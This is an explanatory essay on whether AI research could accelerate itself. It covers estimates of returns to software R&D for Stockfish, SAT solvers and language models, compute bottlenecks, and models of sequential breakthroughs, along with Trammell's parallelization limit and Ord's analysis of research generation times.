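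Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by test growth of 23% a year gives a very different answer, about 2.4. But if r is 0.825, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. On the fitted values, Stockfish's efficiency started out growing much faster than that, and its growth was still slowing. Even near the steady rate, the gap between actual growth and that rate would take about eight years to halve, and the whole record covers only eleven. Division also counts the 2020 jump as normal growth, while the fitted model can treat part of it as luck.

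The fitted value is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 within two standard errors, so r could be above 1. Developers may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and Erdil and his co-authors found no way to correct for this. The new neural network presumably drew on machine-learning research outside chess, which a count of chess tests leaves out. Tests also use computing power as well as developers' time, so 0.825 describes the returns to more experiments, not to more programmers alone.

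Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives its estimate for the chess program Stockfish more weight than its estimates for other software, because the Stockfish data are better. It treats the result as weak evidence against AI software improving itself at an accelerating rate. The strength of that evidence depends on whether research on one chess program resembles AI research in general, which cannot be determined from Stockfish alone.

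### Other software, with one observation each

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for each of the four other kinds of software, so they used Bayesian inference. They measured effort by the number of different authors in OpenAlex, a database of scientific publications. The four kinds include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources. They also include reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and is more efficient when the system needs fewer attempts.

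| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

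All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, yet r is more than twice as high for SAT solvers. The ratios in the table imply that the number of authors grew by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 64% for computer vision.

The evidence for SAT solvers is weaker than the estimate's interval suggests. Erdil and his co-authors inferred the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The interval allows for uncertainty about λ and β but not for an error in the solvers' doubling time.

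The authors' prior gave r a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5, so a single observation narrowed it a great deal. This was partly because they centred the prior on fields near a steady path. When observed progress was much slower than they expected from the prior, the method tended to attribute the difference to diminishing returns.

### Estimates for AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers in each field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields,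 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

The separate exponents behind these estimates are hard to believe. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. The studies of grants and mathematicians suggest crowding instead, as does the Stockfish fit. Ho and Whitfill accept that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic, but hope that r is still roughly right. It would be if the field were on a steady path, because r would then depend only on the two growth rates. But if the true λ is nearer 0.4, a field takes longer to reach that path, and the estimate of r is also less reliable.

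Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that does not depend on papers. They treated research effort as a combination of staff and computing power at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2025. If compute has a weight of ε in research effort and staff have the rest, then on a steady path:

r = growth of software efficiency / [ε × growth of compute + (1 − ε) × growth of staff]

Ho and Whitfill put the continuous annual growth rates at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, where 1.1 means tripling every year. For ε they used compute's share of research spending, assuming that competitive firms pay for each input according to what it contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs,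 gave about 75%. They settled on 67%, which implies an r of about 0.96.

Using 59% or 75% instead changes r only slightly, to 0.99 or 0.93. The growth rate of software efficiency matters more. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a continuous rate of about 0.94 a year, which would lower r to about 0.8. The r for language models therefore appears to be well above 1 when effort is measured by papers, but is slightly below 1 when it is measured by OpenAI's own staff and compute.

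### Counting the people who contribute

Counts of papers and authors measure research effort only indirectly. Someone who contributes to one paper a year counts as much as a full-time specialist, and research that a company keeps secret isn't counted. If secret research has grown faster than published research, effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the estimates of r are too high. The same number of papers can also represent more work than before. Large language models need many people to run and monitor training, and Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of papers does not measure this work directly.

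The estimates depend just as much on how a field is defined. Erdil and colleagues counted a paper as computer vision only if OpenAlex also labelled it as deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was still a small field in 2012, so the number of authors who met both conditions could grow very quickly. Some of these authors were probably experienced vision researchers who had switched to deep learning. If the true research workforce grew half as fast as the count, r for computer vision would be about 2.9 instead of 1.45.

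A narrow definition of the field also leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Today's language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. Ho and Whitfill note that this idea came largely from computer vision, so anyone who counts only language papers would credit language researchers with vision researchers' work. But counting every vision paper would overstate the effort, because most have nothing to do with language models.

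Their estimate for OpenAI has the same problem, because the company uses ideas from universities. Research staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Including academic research would then lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. One counterargument is that academic ideas contribute little because they often fail at the scale of the largest models.

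### Software progress that depends on more compute

The compute used to train AI models has grown throughout the period these estimates cover, so an estimate based only on the number of researchers may attribute to them progress that depended on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how strongly progress in language models depends on compute.

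They started from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that better software made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models and replaced modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7 times, but together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, because their effects partly overlap. With published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total was still below 100 times.

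Gundlach and his co-authors propose as an explanation that the most important advances save more compute as models get larger. One was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with Transformers, the design behind modern language models. At one level of performance in their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The other advance was a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Developers who followed the older rule, from 2020, made their models too large for the amount of data, and the waste grew with the budget.

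When the estimates are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the change to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, the better rule for 3.7-fold, and all the improvements unaffected by scale for 2.6-fold. Together they make training about 3,360 times as efficient. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain comes from the first two advances, which depend on scale. A further factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained and might come from better data or many small improvements.

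Some of the progress included in the 88% would have happened even if compute had stopped growing. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that the gain from Transformers over LSTMs was already about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017, when Transformers appeared, and at least 352-fold by 2023. The growth after 2017 needed only larger budgets, so an estimate of r should credit researchers with the discovery that produced the 77-fold gain, but not with the later growth.

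This bias makes r too high for any forecast in which compute stays fixed or grows more slowly than before. If growing budgets accounted for half of the measured progress in language models, an r of 1.9 would fall to 0.95. Nobody has measured the actual share. The correction could decide whether r is above 1, but software would still have higher returns than the economy as a whole.

Estimates of r also depend on the baseline used to measure efficiency. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type becomes about 63% more efficient each year, even if nobody changes the design. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly improvement. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of output, an analyst could calculate a substantial r using LSTMs as the baseline and an r of zero using ordinary Transformers.

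The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. The experiments were small, and the results for 2023 depend on extending the trend from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to far larger models. A small error in the slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings might have helped the LSTMs.

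### Compute for experiments

AI systems that did research would increase labour much faster than the compute available for experiments, which could lower r. Ho and Whitfill show that if research effort is a product of powers of labour and compute, with exponents of one third and two thirds, then r for labour alone is a third of r for both. This reduces their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32.

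That calculation assumes that labour can replace compute with a particular degree of ease, an assumption Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Ho and Whitfill's summary of the result, labour and compute replace each other fairly easily if useful experiments stay the same size. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cutting r to a third would be too pessimistic in the first case and too optimistic in the second.

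Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The evidence from Transformers supports running larger experiments, since a small test would have missed most of the Transformer's eventual advantage. But researchers can sometimes predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues suggest that further research could improve these predictions.

### Progress outside initial training

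Some omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates for language models cover only initial training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They leave out later training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering, and software that lets it use tools. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using ten times as much compute in initial training. That is about two extra years of progress at the rate Ho and Whitfill assume. Measures of research effort already include many of the researchers responsible for these gains, so counting the gains as well would raise the estimates of r.

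However, reasoning models take more compute to run, which matters if AI systems do research. With a fixed number of chips, halving the compute needed to run a system doubles the number of AI researchers. Halving the compute needed for training lets developers build a more capable system, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that system would be worth. Epoch AI notes that its computer vision data measure training efficiency and its reinforcement learning data measure the number of attempts, so neither directly measures the size of an AI workforce.

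*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proposes separate returns to research effort, r, for efficiency and capability. Under this proposal, progress accelerates only if both values exceed 1, so a high r for efficiency is not enough if capability improves too slowly. Existing estimates do not provide r for capability.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, which is that compute and staff grew together. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Gundlach and his co-authors ran experiments of this second kind, but at scales far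 below that of the largest models. Only a few companies could afford larger experiments.

A third proposal is to separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tried this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The algorithmic changes they covered run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a more recent open model. Their datasets range from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), taken from web pages popular on Reddit, to much larger and more carefully filtered collections from 2025. Patel and Han call it naive to interpret their result as showing that better data produced most of the progress in initial training.

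If data account for most software progress, the number of authors writing about algorithms is a poor measure of the effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill think such a result could make a software-driven intelligence explosion seem less likely, but they add that AI systems might also improve data by filtering them or writing new training problems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it. The effect on r therefore depends on how much of the data work AI systems could do themselves.

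*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, is more pessimistic than Ho and Whitfill about settling the question with experiments in the next year or two. It argues that current AI systems probably cannot do every part of AI research, so they may run out of useful ideas in an experiment even if a later system that could do all the work would not. This is a serious problem for experiments that use AI systems as the researchers, but it matters less for those that give human researchers different compute budgets, which could still show how much past progress depended on compute.

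## Breakthroughs that must come one after another

The idea production function describes progress as continuous, so more effort always brings at least a little more output. Many people think human-level AI instead requires a few particular discoveries that nobody has made yet, called necessary breakthroughs, some of which will become possible only after others. On this view, a forecast depends on how many breakthroughs are still missing, how long each one takes, and how much extra researchers can shorten the wait.

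### Adding up random waits

Suppose a goal needs k discoveries in a fixed order, and researchers can't start on one until they have made the one before it. Each discovery has the same chance of arriving in every year of searching, however long people have already looked. If each takes m years on average, the whole sequence takes k × m years on average. The chance of completing it within t years is

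1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

where x = t/m, the number of discoveries we would expect in that time. Three discoveries that average eight years each take 24 years on average. Over ten years x is 1.25, which gives a 13% chance of finishing, compared with 71% if a single discovery were enough.

| What the goal needs | Average time | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery averaging 8 years | 8 years | 71% |
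| Three averaging 8 years, all pursued at the same time | 15 years | 36% |
| Three averaging 8 years, one after another | 24 years | 13% |
| The same sequence with twice the researchers and λ = 0.5 | 17 years | 26% |
| One discovery averaging 24 years | 24 years | 34% |

Much of the delay comes from having to make the discoveries one after another. If researchers could pursue all three at once, they would need only 15 years on average. The last row has the same average time as the three-step sequence but a much higher chance of early success, because one lucky find would be enough.

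Adding researchers shortens each wait, but crowding limits the benefit. With λ = 0.5, doubling their number cuts the average wait from 8 years to 5.7 and the average total from 24 to 17. Halving the total would take four times as many researchers, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many.

The example assumes that later discoveries are no harder than earlier ones. If each takes one and a half times as long as the last, the waits average 8, 12 and 18 years, or 38 in total. With λ = 0.5, a field would have to multiply its researchers by 2.25 for each new step to keep the waits near eight years, which means growing by about 11% a year.

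Uncertainty about k can raise the chance of early success even when the average k stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one discovery and five discoveries are equally likely to be needed. The average is still three discoveries and 24 years, but the chance of success within ten years rises from 13% to 36%. Nearly all of that 36% comes from the possibility that one discovery is enough. A forecaster who uses only the average will therefore be too confident that success won't come soon.

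### Counting the insights behind AI

In 2018, researchers at the Median Group tried to forecast AI by counting past discoveries. They compiled a dated list of the major technical insights behind current AI, and the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. They defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a machine do more with the same resources, so faster chips and larger budgets don't count.

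Epoch AI describes the Median Group's model in a review of forecasts that uses figures from 2022. The group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the older kind of neural network that Transformers replaced, and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945. To get a forecast, the user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found.

The forecast depends heavily on that guess. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the insights so far came at a steady rate between 1945 and 2018. If they are 80% of the total, the rest will take 18 years at that rate. If they are half, the rest will take 73 years, and if they are a tenth, more than 650 years.

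A user with no definite guess about the total number of insights needed can choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for a total vastly larger than the count so far. In its simplest form, the chance that the goal needs more than c times as many insights as people have found is c^(−a), where the user must choose a. With a = 1, there is an even chance that the total is no more than double the present count. With a = 0.2, that chance is only 13%, and there is an even chance that the total is no more than 32 times the present count. We can't tell from the historical list which value to use.

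In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or human-level AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after 3000. Epoch AI filled in some of the values in its summary by fitting a curve. When its staff rated the models they had reviewed, they gave this one an average weight of 3%, compared with 50% for the model they trusted most.

The low weight seems fair to me as a verdict on the forecast, though not on the attempt to collect the data.

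Insights are hard to count because someone must judge which developments qualify and whether to treat each as one discovery or several. Recent work is especially hard to judge. In 2018 the Transformer was a year old, and few people could have known how influential it would become. If people compiling lists of insights tend to miss recent ones, the count may appear to grow at a steady rate when its growth is actually speeding up.

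The straight line is also a strong assumption about returns to research. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously since 1945, so a steady flow of insights would mean that each researcher now finds far fewer. Epoch AI points out that the assumption is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

A historical list also includes discoveries that people used but that may not have been necessary. Several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well as Transformers, so AI might have reached a similar level by another route. Alternative routes also shorten the wait, because only one has to succeed. If any one of three independent approaches could supply a missing step, and each would take 24 years on average, the first success would come after eight years on average.

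The number of insights still missing is even harder to know. People usually recognise that a discovery was necessary only after they have made it and seen what it allows. Tom Davidson avoids estimating this number in his priors for the arrival of AI by treating research as a series of attempts at a single success, but this leaves out any information about intermediate steps.

### Jumps and small steps

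The sequence model is most useful if progress depends on a few large discoveries. Three steps averaging eight years each would take 24 years on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of about 14 years. If the same progress took 300 steps averaging a month each, the average would still be about 24 years, but the standard deviation would be less than a year and a half. Progress made of many small steps is therefore nearly as smooth as in the idea production function, and a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing what the steps are.

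AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps far above an earlier trend. It found some, including the first nuclear weapons, but large ones were rare. The evidence on software is more mixed. Gains were steady in the domains Grace studied, but some of the textbook algorithms Sherry and Thompson studied improved in sudden jumps.

Language models fall somewhere between the two. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Transformers brought a 77-fold gain at 2017 training budgets. At the rate of software progress that Ho and Whitfill assume, this one discovery would equal about four years of progress. But much of the benefit became visible only as companies trained larger models, so a large discovery can produce a fairly smooth record of progress.

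The economist Robin Hanson studied jumps on a much larger scale, when the whole economy moved to a more productive way of working. He looked at how often such changes had happened and how many times the economy had doubled between them. Epoch AI describes a forecast based on this work that gives a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. Very few of these changes have happened, so the result depends heavily on the distribution the forecaster assumes for the waits between them. A Pareto distribution gives much longer waits than an exponential one. The forecaster must also guess whether AI will cause the next change.

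This evidence suggests that it would be unusual for a breakthrough to suddenly transform a well-funded field, but it can't rule out an undiscovered breakthrough in AI.

### Would a new paradigm mean a long delay?

Much of the current argument is about whether large language models can lead to human-level AI or whether this requires a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are the best-known sceptics. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may use deep learning but will not be language models, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

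Alexander objects to the conclusion that many people draw from such views, which is that human-level AI must be far away. He lists landmark discoveries on the way to current language models:

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | Transformers and large language models |
| 2022 | Training on human feedback, and chatbots |
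| 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning and more computation while answering |

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally important discovery. He expects to wait about sixteen years for one as important as deep learning. He puts the chance of a discovery as important as the Transformer within three years at 25%, and gives the same chance to one as important as deep learning within five.

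Alexander's figures match a simple formula, though he doesn't give one. If T years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). With T = 9 and t = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. This is the Pareto distribution again, with a = 1. The Median Group's model uses the same family of distributions but can give very different dates, because it applies the distribution to the total number of insights, while Alexander applies it to the wait for one discovery.

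The weak point in Alexander's argument is his assumption that one discovery will be enough. If discoveries like the Transformer arrive every nine years on average, with the same chance in each year, the chance of getting at least one within three years is 28%, and the chance of getting at least two is less than 5%. Someone who believes that AI still lacks several things, such as the ability to keep learning after training and a better understanding of the physical world, can accept his dates for each discovery and still expect a long wait.

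The dates also depend on which discoveries are on the list. The list leaves out the LSTM, which the Median Group used as its minimum standard, and has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. In 1983, 16 years into that gap, Lindy's law would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1999. It came 11 years after that. The formula allows for such delays, since it would have given a 37% chance of the landmark coming in 2010 or later, but a range this wide is little help in choosing between a short delay and a long one.

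Alexander considers whether the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last. He argues that fields usually gain researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. Computer chips fit this pattern, but the algorithms that Sherry and Thompson studied do not, so adding researchers to a field doesn't guarantee a steady rate of discovery.

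A new approach might also take years to become useful after someone discovers it. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer. Alexander argues that most of that time went into building up computing power, which companies now have and could quickly apply to a new method. This is plausible if the method runs well on existing chips, but less so if it needs different hardware.

His other argument is that companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives as long as larger language models keep getting better. If that improvement stopped, he expects that they would try the many proposals available, and that progress would continue from the point language models had reached. He therefore thinks that extrapolating from language models may give the right date even if they turn out to be the wrong approach. But the proposals may not work at scale, and nobody knows whether any of them would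 supply what the sceptics think is missing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the sceptics about language models but expects the consequences to be much more sudden. He thinks human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His main evidence is that the human brain's basic design fits into a small genome, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He expects such an algorithm, once found, to need very little further research to surpass people, and about a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022.

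In terms of the sequence model, Byrnes expects one hard discovery followed by almost no wait. The brain shows that a general learning algorithm is possible. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find and use quickly, and neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in highly lucrative technologies, but he argues that simple ideas can still go unnoticed for a long time, citing wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

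Neither example required anyone to reproduce a complicated ability, and in AI, turning a promising method into a useful system has usually taken years of engineering. Byrnes would answer that this history comes from the wrong kind of algorithm. That reply is consistent, but it also means the record of AI research can't provide much evidence for his view. If he is right, forecasters can infer almost nothing about the rate of progress after the discovery from the rate before it. Alexander, by contrast, expects the old trend to continue.

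### How far more researchers can shorten a sequence

With a constant λ, enough researchers could make any wait as short as we like. In practice, part of each step may take a fixed time, because a training run has to finish before anyone can study the result. Suppose this fixed part takes one year of each eight-year step in the earlier example. With λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would cut the other seven years to less than three months. The sequence would then take about 3.7 years instead of 24, and even an unlimited number of researchers would need three years.

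Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, dividing the rest among more processors can make the whole job at most 1/s times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the sequential fraction. It also draws on Brooks's law from software engineering, under which communication effort grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, while a hundred form 4,950.

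Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. Gustafson's law, from 1988, covers the case where people use extra processors to take on a larger job. Similarly, a laboratory with far more researchers may not be able to shorten a training run, but it can try many more ideas in each round, which raises the chance that the round succeeds.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The economist Philip Trammell adds a limit of this kind to the economists' model of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Earlier models allow for crowding but still assume that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that however many engineers joined a factory that makes robots today, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements,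 install them, test them and repeat the process.

He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment themselves or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up their work and combine the results. Simulators that let engineers test many designs at once are one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. In the notation of the idea production function, the proposal becomes

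growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × min(I, P)^λ

where P is the largest research effort that current tools can use at once, and min(I, P) is the smaller of I and P. While P is above I, the equation is the same as before. Once I rises above P, extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve. If the tools could use only 50 times the original effort, for example, a thousandfold increase with λ = 0.4 would make progress less than five times as fast, instead of 16 times.

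The limit matters most if AI systems do the research. In the standard feedback model, better software on a fixed stock of chips increases the effective number of AI researchers in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P keeps up with research effort, the standard result holds. If P grows somewhat more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

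We can find the boundary by supposing that P is proportional to A^p. When P is the scarcer of the two, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λp − β), so it rises only if p is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which gives an r of 1.5. It assumes P is the limit from the start in every row except the first.

| Value of p | Growth rate after A has risen 1,000-fold |
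|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4 times as high |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as high |
| 0.67 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | half as high |

An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough for acceleration. At 1.2, the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, P would have to grow more than 83% as fast as A. At 1.9, the upper end, 53% would be enough. An r below 1 rules out acceleration with fixed chips, as in the standard model.

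The starting level of P also matters. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies of one system begin with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. This could raise P a great deal when AI systems take over research. If P starts at ten times the research effort and p is 0.5, the limit takes effect once A has risen a hundredfold. If P starts at a thousand times the research effort, A can rise a millionfold first, so a limit that is certain to matter eventually may come too late to affect the period forecasters care about.

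Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit in AI research. First, experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and faster chips can shorten this wait but more chips cannot. Second, researchers must avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI system tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group of people. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

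These are reasons to believe that P exists, but they don't show how large it is or how fast it grows. Trammell thinks tools for working in parallel have usually improved fast enough that the main constraint was a shortage of researchers. He doesn't measure this, and he says the question has barely been studied. AI could also speed up research in ways that P doesn't restrict, for example if each system became better at choosing experiments.

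He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. The fixed time would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. In the underlying paper, he also suggests studying the history of improvements to such a model. If each improvement works by itself, different teams could have found them all at the same time. If some work only alongside earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

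In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from different components overlapped, which is slight evidence against each gain depending on the last. But researchers could not have measured the full value of Transformers before larger models existed.

### The time between research rounds

Even if AI researchers worked together perfectly, each improvement would take time to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time an AI system takes to help create a better system that can begin the next round of research. Most models of AI improving itself leave out this delay and assume that any gain in ability speeds up research immediately.

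This assumption has a large effect on the mathematics. Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² per year. If the gains feed back continuously, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If they feed back once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. A stays finite under any rule for the size of the gains, as long as the rounds have a fixed length.

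To allow for rounds of different lengths, Ord writes T₁ for the length of the first round, T₂ for the second, and so on. He proves that A grows past every limit before some finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time;
- the gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition is the hard one to meet. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so A stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it enormously. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total length is finite, and A becomes infinite within that time even if each round adds only the same small amount.

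A model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 shows how this could happen. Computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on they become 16 times as fast every year, which is exponential growth at a constant rate.

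Ord thinks such a minimum length is very likely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and improving the initial training of a language model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects such changes to eventually stop yielding improvements if the model itself stays the same. He sketches a path in which growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as the rounds get shorter, settles at a much faster exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and slows as AI nears some upper limit.

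Ord's theorem doesn't determine the minimum length of a round, which is a matter of engineering judgement. For a forecast, how short that minimum is matters more than whether one exists. If rounds could shrink to a day and each doubled A, growth would reach any practical limit within months, and it would matter little that A never became infinite in a finite time. The length of a round is also hard to measure, because developers improve chips, training and surrounding software at the same time, each on its own cycle. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their cycles take, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

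If a goal needs a fixed number of successive rounds, multiplying that number by the minimum length of a round gives a lower bound on the total time. Twenty rounds of at least three months each take at least five years, however many researchers work on them. The bound is useful only if someone can estimate the number of rounds, which is as uncertain as the number of missing insights.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than ten years away. But he doesn't regard slower growth as safe. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

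## Forecasts based on the growth of human research effort and compute

The older forecasts of human-level AI treat AI like any other field. In these forecasts, people do the research with the help of computers and AI contributes nothing to its own progress, so the date depends on how fast the number of researchers and the amount of compute grow. Robin Hanson, who worked in AI before he became an economist, instead asked researchers how far they had come, without using either input.

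### Hanson's survey

In 2012, Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that work on probability in AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at a conference he attended that year roughly agreed. At that speed, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. He kept asking specialists the same question until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers in a table, and its last column extrapolates some of them linearly.

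| Subfield and year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Language, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Human-understandable explanation, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median of these extrapolations is 372 years, counted from 2020. When machine-learning researchers answered a similar question in a 2016 survey, the median was 36 years. Much of the gap comes from differences in respondents' experience. The answers of the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while those of respondents with less than ten years implied 24.

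We would expect this if progress had sped up. Suppose a field covered 1% of the distance in one decade and 9% in the next. Someone who saw both decades would extrapolate 5% a decade and expect the rest to take another 180 years, while someone who arrived for the second would extrapolate 9% and expect 100. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents reported acceleration, which a linear extrapolation does not account for.

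The answers about language have held up poorly. In 2016 Henry Kautz thought language research had come 10% of the way, though he had noticed progress accelerating over the previous five years. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, and a forecast of 180 more years now looks far too long. "Distance" also has no agreed unit. If the distance covered had been doubling every five years, a field at 10% would have needed about 17 more years.

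### What would halving the inputs have cost?

A question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) bears more directly on returns to effort. Researchers estimated how much less progress the field would have made if it had received less of one input, in most cases over the past decade.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers of the same quality | 25% |
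| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

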